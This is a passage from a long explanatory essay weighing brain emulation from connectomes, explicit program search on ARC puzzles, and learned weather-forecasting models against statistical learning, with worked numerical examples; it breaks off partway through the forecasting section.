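The map becomes a table of numbers, A, with a row and a column for every neuron. The size of the entry Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The entry is positive if neuron j excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. Nearly all the entries are zero, since only about 0.01% of the possible pairs in a fly's brain have a synapse between them.

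Most simulations then treat each neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Incoming signals push its voltage V up or down, and the voltage leaks back towards a resting value V₀ when they stop. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. One simple version of the equation is:

τ · dV/dt = V₀ − V + g

Here τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks, and g is the input from other neurons. When neuron j fires, it adds w · Aᵢⱼ to the input of neuron i, where w is the effect of one synapse, and this addition fades over a few milliseconds. A computer moves the equation forward in short steps of length Δt:

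new V = V + (Δt/τ) · (V₀ − V + g)

Suppose, for illustration, that V₀ is −52 millivolts, the threshold is −45, τ is 20 milliseconds, w is 0.3 millivolts and each step lasts one millisecond. A neuron is at −46 millivolts when three others fire. Two are excitatory, with 60 and 100 synapses onto it, and the third is inhibitory, with 40. Their combined input is 0.3 × (60 + 100 − 40) = 36 millivolts, and the leak contributes −52 − (−46) = −6 millivolts. The voltage rises by (1/20) × (36 − 6) = 1.5 millivolts to −44.5, which is above the threshold, so the neuron fires.

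If the neuron with 100 synapses had stayed silent, the input would have been 6 millivolts, which would have cancelled the leak and kept the voltage at −46. If w had been 0.15 instead of 0.3, the original three signals would have raised the voltage only to −45.4, and the receiving neuron would not have fired in that step.

The map supplies only the 60, the 100 and the 40, not the resting voltage, the threshold, the rate of leakage, the strength of each synapse or the delay before a signal arrives. Electron microscope images contain little information about which chemicals a neuron releases, so researchers have to predict whether the 40 should have a minus sign. The images also often don't show gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells.

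Experiments on worms suggest that these gaps matter. In a study described by Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers used light to stimulate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often spread in ways the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Pospisil and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose using similar experiments to measure how strongly each fly neuron affects the others. If neurons without a shared synapse have little direct effect on each other, the wiring map reduces the number of pairs to test about ten-thousandfold.

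### Two ways to fill the gaps

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues filled the gaps as simply as possible. Their model contains more than 127,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses from the FlyWire map of an adult fruit fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, taken from earlier studies, and used existing predictions of which neurons were excitatory. They tuned only the effect per synapse, w in the equation above, so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

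The team then activated other taste neurons in the model, and neurons that detect movement of the antennae, to see which cells responded. They compared the results with recordings from real flies and with experiments that switched particular neurons on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of 164 predictions were correct. The model also indicated that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

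This is the best evidence so far for the argument from copying. Tuning one number can't have put much information about feeding or grooming into the model, so most of that information must have come from the wiring. But feeding and antennal grooming are innate, and biologists already understood both circuits well. The model's neurons were also silent until someone stimulated them, unlike those of a living fly. Pospisil and colleagues analysed the fly's wiring mathematically and found that activity tends to stay within small groups of neurons, and that these groups have little effect on one another. If so, a crude model could get one reflex right even if it were wrong about much of the rest of the brain.

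In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled a system that repeats almost the same circuit in hundreds of columns. This repetition let them use detailed maps of a small region to build a network of about 45,000 neurons in 721 columns. The maps fixed which neurons connected and by how many synapses. The maps did not give the resting voltage and speed of each type of neuron, or the strength of a synapse between any two types, so the team used training to estimate these values.

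To find the unknown values, the team showed the network scenes from an animated film, converted into signals for the fly's hexagonal array of light receptors. A training program adjusted the values until a second, conventional network could read the direction and speed of movement from the simulated neurons. The simulated cells resembled real ones in ways the team had not trained for. For example, the T4 and T5 cells responded to movement in particular directions, as they do in living flies. The results depended heavily on correct wiring and signs.

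The measured wiring and statistical learning therefore both contributed a lot. Training also depended on decades of research showing that the circuit detects motion, which gave the team a goal to train it on. Nobody could write a similar goal for most of a human brain.

### The fly with a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is a senior scientist, connected his team's brain model to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly walked, groomed itself and searched for food, and Eon had not trained the brain model on fly behaviour. Nexithon gives the simulated fly's accuracy as 91%, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that score for Shiu's 2024 model, which had no body.

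The demonstration is weaker evidence than the 2024 experiments because so much of it happened outside the copied brain. FlyWire covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries commands to the legs. Eon therefore had to infer which movements the brain activity corresponded to and connect that activity to the body. The body came from the NeuroMechFly project, whose first version had learned to walk stably and realistically before anyone attached a copied brain to it. The demonstration shows that signals from the brain model can steer a body, but not that the map contains all the information needed for walking.

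*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 3 September 2026) presents a newer map, made by the HHMI Janelia research campus, Google and other partners, that covers a male fly's whole central nervous system. The map contains about 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections, and took an estimated 44 person-years to proofread. Only about 40% of the connections have proofread neurons on both sides.

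Within days, people were posting videos of the fly playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked for the code behind the videos and found that most of the demonstrations he could trace did not use the copied wiring all the way from sensation to movement. The person who made the Beat Saber video said that the system was overtrained on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what the fly saw. Other projects trained a flexible network to turn the fly's neural activity into game controls, or trained the copied connections themselves.

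Training of this kind can make almost any large network look competent, because an added network that is flexible enough can find useful patterns even in the activity of neurons wired at random. A fair test would be to shuffle the connections, repeat the training and check whether the fly got worse at the game. Mineault thinks that some projects may lead to real science, but that getting an intact connectome to control a body using input from that body's senses is still a research problem.

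### Worms, fish and mice

A wiring map has not been enough to simulate the worm *C. elegans* fully, even though the worm has only about 300 neurons and biologists published its connectome in 1986. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls, but not one with the animal's full range of behaviour. Researchers had the wiring long before they could record the activity of many neurons at once in a moving worm, and they still can't record all of them.

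BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of the worm *C. elegans*, includes 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, a body with 96 muscles, and sensory feedback from its surroundings. It zigzags towards attractive chemicals much as real worms do. Its developers checked five neurons against electrical recordings, then used optimization to choose synapse properties that reproduced the activity seen in living worms. No simulation yet includes the worm's neuropeptides, a family of more than 300 signalling molecules.

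Other researchers have trained neural networks to predict the worm's neural activity without using its wiring. With recordings from 284 worms, the predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. The team estimated that predicting nine times as far ahead would take about 30 times as much data, or recordings from some 8,400 worms. This suggests that the choice between copying and learning is partly a choice between kinds of data. A wiring map rules out most possible models before any fitting begins, while researchers without one have to narrow down the models using recordings alone.

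Young zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons and transparent bodies, so researchers can record activity across most of the brain with a microscope. The ZAPBench data set covers more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours, but at about one image a second, roughly a hundred times too slow to track the fastest cells. By late 2025 teams had scanned whole fish brains but had not finished proofreading the resulting maps. Partial maps are already useful. Researchers used a map of about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem to build a simple model that correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons in 20 other fish would respond to eye position.

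A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest finished scan covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The Blue Brain Project, which began before such maps existed, built a model of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons. Its software connected neurons largely based on how close their branches came to each other. The model reproduced some recorded activity, but different combinations of neuron and synapse properties can produce similar activity, so a match doesn't prove that the model produces that activity the same way the brain does.

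### The distance to a human brain

The largest human sample mapped at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Software identified about 16,000 cells in it, but the first release included only 104 that people had fully checked, which took over three and a half hours per cell. At that rate, checking the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

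The cost of mapping neurons is falling quickly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the longer report, shows it dropping from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. Zanichelli and colleagues put recent zebrafish projects at about $100 per neuron. Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at that price and $86 billion at $1 per neuron.

Recording neurons' activity is a harder limit on brain simulation than mapping their connections. Researchers can take as long as they need to scan a dead brain, but recording requires a living one, whose tissue scatters light. No foreseeable method can record every neuron in even a mouse, so researchers will have to infer how most neurons behave from their shape and chemistry.

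Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. A team using about 14,000 graphics chips has run a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, at 1/65 to 1/119 of real-time speed. But the network is not a copy of a human brain, because its wiring came from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres, and the individual connections were random within those limits. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, emulating a human brain is probably a few decades away.

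### Does a copied brain avoid learning?

Even if someone completes a copy of a brain, statistical learning will probably have helped to make it. In 2018, tracing a fly neuron largely by hand took 11 hours on average, so tracing 140,000 would have taken nearly 800 working years. FlyWire used trained software to outline the neurons in grey images, a task much like reading digits, and needed 33 person-years of proofreading.

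This use of learning only saves labour. The software learns what the edges of neurons look like, not how a fly decides to eat. Biologists mapped the worm's nervous system without such software, marking neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens, in a project that took 15 years.

Fitting the unknown properties of neurons is a more serious qualification, because the fitted values help determine what the model computes. Better measurements could replace some of this fitting. In mouse cortex, for example, larger synapses are reliably stronger, so researchers can partly infer a synapse's strength from a scan. But for mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend training models on small animals to predict how neurons behave from their structure, then applying those models to larger brains, which would make statistical learning central to the project.

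The second objection is that the brain being copied has already learned. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares scanning a brain to reading out the weights of an artificial neural network. Copying the trained digit network to another computer involves no training, but the copy can read digits only because someone trained the original. An adult's knowledge of language, faces and arithmetic also came from experience. To the extent that brains learn statistically, a copy of an adult brain contains the results of statistical learning.

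This objection is weaker for flies. Mineault notes that wiring varies little between flies and largely determines what their circuits do, whereas learning determines much of what a mammal's cortex does. Nexithon argues from Eon's fly that the hard part of intelligence may be the wiring, not the learning algorithm. That may be true of insect reflexes, because evolution supplied their wiring. But learning produces part of the wiring in a mammal's cortex, so the comparison doesn't apply there.

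Builders could instead copy a newborn's brain, which would contain far less learned knowledge than an adult's. The copy would be something like Turing's child machine, and it would have to learn.

The third objection is that most existing simulations can't learn. The connections in Shiu's model and Eon's fly never change, so neither can form a lasting memory, although real flies remember rejection by a mate and the outcomes of fights. Zanichelli and colleagues' computing estimates also leave out long-term changes in synapses. These changes happen over hours or days through complicated chemistry that researchers can't yet follow closely in living tissue.

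A brain with fixed connections might still be intelligent for a while. People with profound amnesia can reason and hold a conversation, and language models solve new problems without changing their weights. But an emulation with fixed connections could not master a new profession, and Sandberg and Bostrom say an emulation reproduces what is typical of a species only if it has a full capacity to learn. Adding that capacity would solve the problem, but the simulation would then adjust its own connections in response to experience, which comes close to statistical learning.

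The three objections concern how engineers would make the copy, where its knowledge came from and what it could do later. A defender of copying can accept them all, because none shows that a faithful copy of an intelligent brain would fail to be intelligent. If brains are computable and details below some level don't matter, then running the right model is enough for intelligence, whether its connections came from a scan, a training program or chance. Statistical learning would then be unnecessary in principle, although any adult brain available to copy would have needed it to develop.

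The fly research supports this reply only in part. Shiu's team showed that a model built from measured wiring, with one tuned parameter, can reproduce parts of two innate behaviours. No experiment has yet shown that a copy of an animal's brain retains an ability the animal learned during its life.

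## Searching for explicit programs instead of training networks, 2015 to 2026

Handwritten rules and brain simulations both depend on knowledge that somebody already has. In program induction, a computer instead searches for an explicit program that accounts for given examples. The result can be as readable as a programmer's work, even though nobody knew it beforehand.

### A language, a score and a search

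The method needs a small language of operations, a score for comparing programs and a way to search them. The puzzle below has two solved examples on a three-by-three grid. A 0 is an empty cell, the other digits are colours, and slashes separate the rows.

| Example | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 2 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 |
| Second | 1 1 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 2 2 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 |

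Suppose the language has five operations: mirror the grid left to right, flip it top to bottom, rotate it a quarter-turn clockwise, drop all the coloured cells to the bottom, and change every 1 to a 2. No single operation turns the first input into the first output, but four of the 25 two-step programs do. Each combines the colour change with either mirroring or rotating, in either order. In the second example, rotating would put the two coloured cells in a column instead of a row, so only the two programs that mirror the grid fit both examples. They always give the same answer, so a solver can run either one on a new grid.

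The score is measured in bits. Choosing one of five operations takes about 2.3 bits, so a program that mirrors and recolours takes 4.6. Mirroring alone takes only 2.3 bits but gets three cells wrong across the two examples. Correcting each cell takes about 6.5 bits, to specify which of nine cells it is and which of ten colours it should have. This brings the total for mirroring alone to 2.3 + 3 × 6.5 = 21.8 bits. Listing both outputs cell by cell would take about 60. The two-step program has the lowest score, since a program that flips the grid, rotates it twice and recolours it also fits both examples but takes 9.3 bits.

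Adding up bits this way is equivalent to applying Bayes' theorem. A program of L bits gets a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ, as in Solomonoff's ideal method, and the program with the smallest total is the most probable one given the examples.

The search is the hard part because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With five operations, there are 25 two-step programs, 3,125 five-step programs and nearly ten million ten-step programs. One language that researchers use for real puzzles of this kind has 160 operations. Even if each operation could be applied in only one way, the language would allow 655 million four-step programs and about 10²² ten-step programs. A computer testing a million programs a second would need about 350 million years to test all the ten-step programs.

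### Characters from one example

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum made the search manageable for handwriting in *Human-Level Concept Learning through Probabilistic Program Induction* (2015). Their system represents each character as a program for drawing it, which specifies the number of pen strokes, the small movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to the earlier ones. Running the program twice gives two slightly different drawings, as when a person writes the same letter twice.

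Given one image of an unfamiliar character, the system traces its lines and proposes several ways a pen could have drawn them. It then prefers the programs for which this product is largest:

P(program) · P(image | program)

The first term measures how plausible the program is as a way of drawing a character, and the second measures how well it explains this image. The system estimated the first term from pen recordings of characters in 30 alphabets, which showed how common different movements are and how strokes usually join.

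In the main test, people and programs saw one example of a new character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, the program-induction system 3.3%, and a deep convolutional network 13.5%. Judges who tried to tell the system's drawings of new characters from people's were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The comparison slightly favoured the program-induction system, because it had learned from pen movements while the network had only images. By 2017 Pranav Shyam and colleagues had trained a network that was wrong 1.5% of the time, using extra training data. The early advantage of programs was therefore that they needed less data, since networks trained on more data could match them at recognition.

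### A library that grows

Lake's team chose the basic parts of its programs. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, adds new operations to the language in which it writes programs. It searches for programs that solve a set of problems, then looks for pieces of code that recur in them. It adds a piece to its library as a new operation if this reduces the combined length of the library and the programs.

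Suppose that mirroring followed by recolouring keeps turning up in the grid language. If that pair becomes a sixth operation, a program that uses it twice shrinks from four steps to two, and the search has to consider 36 two-step programs instead of 625 four-step ones. But every step now has six options instead of five, so a library full of rarely used operations would slow the search down.

DreamCoder also trains a neural network to predict which operations a new problem will need. The network learns from problems DreamCoder has solved and from problems it makes up by running random programs. If the network gives the right operation a probability of one half at each of ten steps, a search guided by its predictions will need about a thousand attempts on average, instead of up to 10²².

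DreamCoder started with basic operations on lists, built up concepts such as "the nth largest number", and used them to find a sorting program in under ten minutes. The same program is 32 calls long when written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. DreamCoder also found 93% of 60 physics formulas from numerical examples.

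Both systems produce symbolic programs, but they do so by statistical means. Lake's system estimated its probabilities from recorded drawings, and DreamCoder's library and network both depend on the problems it was trained on. Their success supports the view that symbolic programs are a good form for knowledge, but not the view that a machine can do without fitting anything to data.

### The ARC puzzles

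François Chollet, then at Google, created the best-known test for program induction. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a particular task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can make a system as skilled as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it starts with and the experience it gets.

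His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles like the one above, usually with larger grids. Each puzzle shows a few solved examples of a hidden rule, and the solver must produce the output for a new input. No two puzzles have the same rule, and the rules use only concepts that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) points out that this is awkward for both traditions, because programmers can't write the rules in advance and two to six examples are too few for ordinary deep learning.

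Explicit search won the first ARC contest, in 2020. Johan Wind, who competed as "icecuber", wrote 142 operations after studying the public puzzles, and his program looked for chains of up to four operations that fitted each puzzle's examples. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles without training a network. The contest entries solved different puzzles, and combined they could have solved about half. These results exposed a weakness in the test, since fast computers could solve many of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of short programs. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced a harder set of puzzles in the same format. According to Case and Danger, its designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each puzzle in the set.

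### A solver without a neural network

Case and Danger's own solver, AlexNot, shows how far explicit search can get on the harder set. It runs an evolutionary search for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples, repeatedly altering promising programs and keeping the better results. Handwritten pattern-matchers for basic concepts guide the search. AlexNot keeps many candidate programs and gives more weight to answers from higher-scoring ones, and a person can read all of its reasoning.

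Case and Danger report that AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, equivalent to solving 16 out of 120. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the winning score in that year's contest was 24%. The winner, a neural system called NVARC, cost about $0.20 per puzzle, about 5,700 times as much as AlexNot. A combination of the two scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so AlexNot seems to solve some puzzles that NVARC misses.

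AlexNot's score is less reliable than the combined score, because anyone designing a solver can study the public puzzles. It would also be hard to raise AlexNot's score by spending more on it. Spending 20 cents, as NVARC does, would allow 5,700 times as much searching, but a blind search through a language of 160 operations would then reach programs less than two steps longer. AlexNot's search isn't blind, but longer programs are still much harder to find.

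Small networks that train only on puzzles are a fairer comparison than the largest AI models. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer that scored 44% on the original puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about half of AlexNot's score. CompressARC, which starts with an untrained network for each puzzle and looks for the puzzle's shortest description, scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest. But a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, later scored 35.69% on the leaderboard, higher than AlexNot and NVARC together, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

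Whether AlexNot avoids statistical learning depends on how the term is defined. Under a broad definition it doesn't, because it uses data to set a program's structure so that the program works on a new case. But it uses only a handful of examples, far fewer than the substantial pool of data that Rothschild associates with statistical learning. Most of its knowledge of grids comes from the operations and pattern-matchers its programmers wrote. Anthropic's Claude models helped with its code and research, so trained networks contributed to its development. AlexNot is therefore good evidence that a machine can solve some unfamiliar problems without a neural network, but weaker evidence that people can build such a machine without the help of neural networks.

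### Networks that propose the programs

Systems that kept the search but used a trained model to propose programs scored much higher. SOAR, which ARC Prize honoured in 2025, has a language model write programs, improves them by evolutionary search, then trains the model on its own attempts. It solved up to 52% of the original ARC puzzles without a handmade language of grid operations.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) applies the idea to the harder puzzles. Several copies of an open-source language model separately write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. This system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to an ARC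 Prize result quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

All of these systems cost more to run than AlexNot, but by very different amounts. Frieder's system had twelve hours on four graphics chips for the contest's 240 hidden puzzles. That is 12 minutes of chip time per puzzle, or probably 15 to 20 cents at ordinary rental prices. It scored more than six times as high as AlexNot at roughly 5,000 times the cost. Large commercial models can cost far more. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle, about 450,000 times AlexNot's cost. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra cost only one cent per puzzle, it would be nearly 300 times as expensive as AlexNot.

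These figures exclude training costs, which AlexNot doesn't have. A model trained on much of the internet has also had far more experience than AlexNot, so its higher score doesn't by itself prove greater intelligence by Chollet's definition. But for anyone who needs the puzzles solved, 87% at 20 cents is much more useful than 13% at almost no cost.

### Programs for people's mistakes

Cognitive scientists have long wanted explicit programs that describe how people reason, but had to write them by hand, which limited the programs to small problems. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, published in November 2026 by LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, including Lake, described a way to automate much of this work. The team modelled the wrong answers that people gave to the original ARC puzzles. After removing near misses and copied grids, they had 7,402 wrong attempts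 by 1,387 people.

For each puzzle, the team started with a program that solves it. People had already written such programs for half of the puzzles, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote most of the others. Another Gemini model was then given a person's wrong answer and proposed changes to a few lines of the correct program, making 15 attempts for each distinct answer. The team ran every altered program and kept those that reproduced the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in all but the smallest grids.

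In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues found programs for 49.1% of the wrong attempts. On puzzles with handwritten solutions, these programs were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct programs. The method also tends to shorten programs when it reproduces correct answers, but only by 5.2%, so people do seem to settle for rules that are too simple.

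The language model mainly made the search feasible. The team also tried every possible change to a single line of the handwritten programs. This produced 16.7 million candidates, took about 16 hours on 52 processor cores, and reproduced 25.8% of the wrong attempts on those puzzles. The language model reproduced 52.5% with about 40,000 candidates, because it could make plausible changes to several lines at once.

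A program that gives the same answer as a person may not be the rule the person used. Half of the wrong answers the method could explain fitted at least two programs. In tests with planted errors, the method recovered the exact faulty program only about two-thirds of the time. It also can't add lines to a program, so it probably misses people who make a rule too complicated. Still, it produced thousands of explicit models, more than any group of psychologists would have had time to write. The labour that held back expert systems is much less of an obstacle when a trained model writes the programs and a computer checks the results.

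### The case for building symbols in

These results fit part of what supporters of neurosymbolic systems have argued for decades. Such systems combine a trained neural network with explicit symbolic machinery. Case and Danger summarize the motivation: symbolic AI is rigorous but inflexible, neural networks are the reverse, and people seem to have both logic and intuition.

Marcus gave a more specific argument in the late 1990s. Suppose a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, but the training examples are all even, so they all end in 0. A person who sees 1010 copied as 1010 and 0110 as 0110 will expect 1111 to give 1111. The network Marcus examined would give 1110. Each of its output units had its own weights, so the last unit, which had only learned to produce 0, could not use what the other units had learned about copying. A program that outputs x for any input x would copy 1111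 correctly.

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus concluded that a mind needs variables, rules that apply to any value of those variables, ways to combine symbols into larger structures, and ways to keep track of particular individuals as well as general kinds. He has never denied that networks are useful, especially for perception, but he thinks networks without this machinery will generalize unreliably beyond their training data, so engineers should build it in.

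Most researchers in the survey that Scientific American described also doubted that neural networks alone would be enough, but they answered before the models of 2026 existed. The meaning of "alone" is unclear for a system like Frieder's, where a network writes programs and an ordinary computer runs them.

### Symbols that training produces

The main reply is that networks can learn to manipulate symbols, so engineers don't have to build that ability in. Marcus's copying example depends on each position having separate weights. A transformer uses the same weights at every position and can move a symbol from one part of its input to another, so what it learns about copying at one position applies at others.

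In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported finding mechanisms of this kind inside language models. They gave the models sequences of unfamiliar words that followed a pattern such as ABA, in which the third word repeats the first. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions, labelled each word by its role in the pattern. Other heads predicted the next role, and a third group looked up the word that belonged in it. When the researchers copied the activity of these heads from one pattern to another, the models' answers changed accordingly. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues used the same kind of pattern to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules over variables and that the networks of the time could not.

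Models also write down symbols when symbols are useful. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the model, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, played small games whose rules and goals it had to discover. It wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested.

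In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI model creates and manipulates symbolic world models. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and complained that outsiders know little about how the system works. He is right that explicit symbols turned out to be useful. But a trained model produced these symbols, which is also evidence against the claim that engineers have to design the symbolic part themselves.

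Astra relied on more than its written notes. In ARC Prize's tests, its best score was 62.7% with a setup that carried forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Nobody outside OpenAI can read that reasoning, so it is unclear how much of what the notes left out was symbolic.

Other models' errors suggest that they often follow rules too. LeGris and colleagues applied their method to two open language models and found programs for 51.5% to 62.8% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. The most accurate model's mistakes were also more likely than the least accurate model's to match rules that fitted some of the examples. This evidence covers only the models' answers, and a network could produce a rule-like answer without representing the rule.

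None of this makes a network's symbol handling exact. A network that has learned to use variables can still occasionally pick the wrong value, whereas a program that copies x always copies the right value unless the computer fails. The best ARC systems reduce this problem by using an explicit interpreter to test the programs their models write against the solved examples. This rules out programs that don't fit, but a program can fit every example and still have the wrong rule.

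## Weather forecasting: known equations against learned models, 2022 to 2026

Program induction searches for rules nobody has written down. In weather forecasting, physicists have known the main rules for more than a century, and programmers have spent decades turning them into simulations. Forecasting is therefore a clear test of whether fitting a model to data is the efficient way to find good approximations. If a network that starts without the equations can beat a mature program that has them, learning has an advantage even in tasks whose rules people can write down.

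### How a simulation makes a forecast

A numerical forecasting program divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, stacked in layers, and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of each one. It uses the equations of physics to calculate how every box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the updated values until it reaches the day it is forecasting.

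Suppose a west wind of 10 metres per second blows along a row of boxes that are 10 kilometres wide. In a step of 300 seconds the air moves 3 kilometres, so three-tenths of the air in each box comes from the box to its west. If a box is at 15°C and its western neighbour is at 11°C, the new temperature is:

15 − 0.3 × (15 − 11) = 13.8°C

A step of 1,200 seconds would carry the air 12 kilometres, past the whole neighbouring box, and in this simple scheme the errors would grow until the results were useless. Smaller boxes therefore need shorter steps. Halving the boxes' width in both horizontal directions gives four times as many boxes and twice as many steps, so the computer does eight times the work.

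The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs the leading simulation. Its most detailed forecasts have used a grid spacing of a tenth of a degree, or roughly ten kilometres. Many clouds are smaller than that, so the program can't calculate them from the basic equations. Instead, scientists write approximate formulas for the average effect of clouds and turbulence on each grid box. They tune some of the numbers in these formulas against observations, so even this handwritten program is partly fitted to data.

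The simulation also needs a starting state, but observations don't cover every box. The centre therefore corrects its previous forecast for the present moment using new observations, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. If the forecast is 15°C with a typical error of one degree, and a thermometer with a typical error of half a degree reads 16°C, the best estimate is 15.8°C. Small mistakes in the starting state grow quickly, so the centre also runs the simulation 50 times from slightly different states. This set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and its spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

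### How a network makes a forecast

A learned model skips the equations. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, write the method in one line:

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, M is a neural network and θ is its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network can take the weather at one past moment and predict the weather six or twelve hours later. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 six-hour steps.

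Most of these networks learn from ERA5, the European centre's reconstruction of past weather. The centre made it by running a simulation over past decades and correcting it with observations from each period. A network can beat the kind of simulation that produced its training data because it learns to predict the next corrected state, and the corrections include changes in the weather that the simulation alone would have missed. *GraphCast* (2022) points out that traditional simulations get better with more computing power but can't directly use historical weather data to improve.

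The early networks produced a single forecast and learned to minimize its squared error. If a storm might go either north or south, the forecast with the lowest expected error is a weak storm smeared across both paths. Google DeepMind's GenCast avoids this by starting from random noise and gradually refining it into one possible next state of the weather, based on the previous two states. Different noise gives a different forecast, so GenCast can produce an ensemble.

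*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) introduced Functional Generative Networks (FGN), a faster DeepMind method that trains a network to minimise a score for a whole ensemble of forecasts. In its basic form, the score is the average error of the forecasts minus half the average difference between two forecasts picked at random, where the same forecast can be picked twice. Suppose two forecasts put the wind at 20 and 30 metres per second, and the true speed is 30. The average error and the average difference are both 5, so the score is 2.5. If both forecasts had been 25, the score would have been 5. When the outcome is uncertain, the network therefore does better if its forecasts cover the plausible range than if they all predict the average.

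### The cost of a forecast

Sun and colleagues report that trained networks run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best simulations. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) report that their model, GenCast, makes a 15-day forecast in eight minutes. GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, makes a ten-day global forecast in under a minute.

Much of the saving in computation comes from longer time steps. A simulation with 300-second steps needs 72 of them to cover six hours, while a network can cover the same period in one step. The networks also use a coarser grid, usually a quarter of a degree, which has about a sixth as many columns of air as a grid of a tenth of a degree.

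Learned models also differ a lot in how much computation they need. According to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), GenCast runs its network 39 times for each twelve-hour step, or 1,170 times for a 15-day forecast. FGN runs its network only 60 times, but that network has three times as many weights. On the chips Chalumeau and colleagues used, each GenCast forecast took about half an hour, while NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 took about a minute.

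Training takes a lot of computation relative to a single forecast, but little per forecast when spread across many. Sun and colleagues needed seven days on four graphics chips to train one version of FourCastNet, an older model that requires less computation. These figures exclude the work of reconstructing past weather and estimating the present state, which weather centres do with their simulations.

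### From GraphCast to the 2026 hurricane season

GraphCast, published in Science in 2023, was more accurate than the best operational single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 targets. Each target combines a quantity, such as temperature at a certain height, with how far ahead it is forecast. GenCast, published in Nature in 2024, beat the European centre's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

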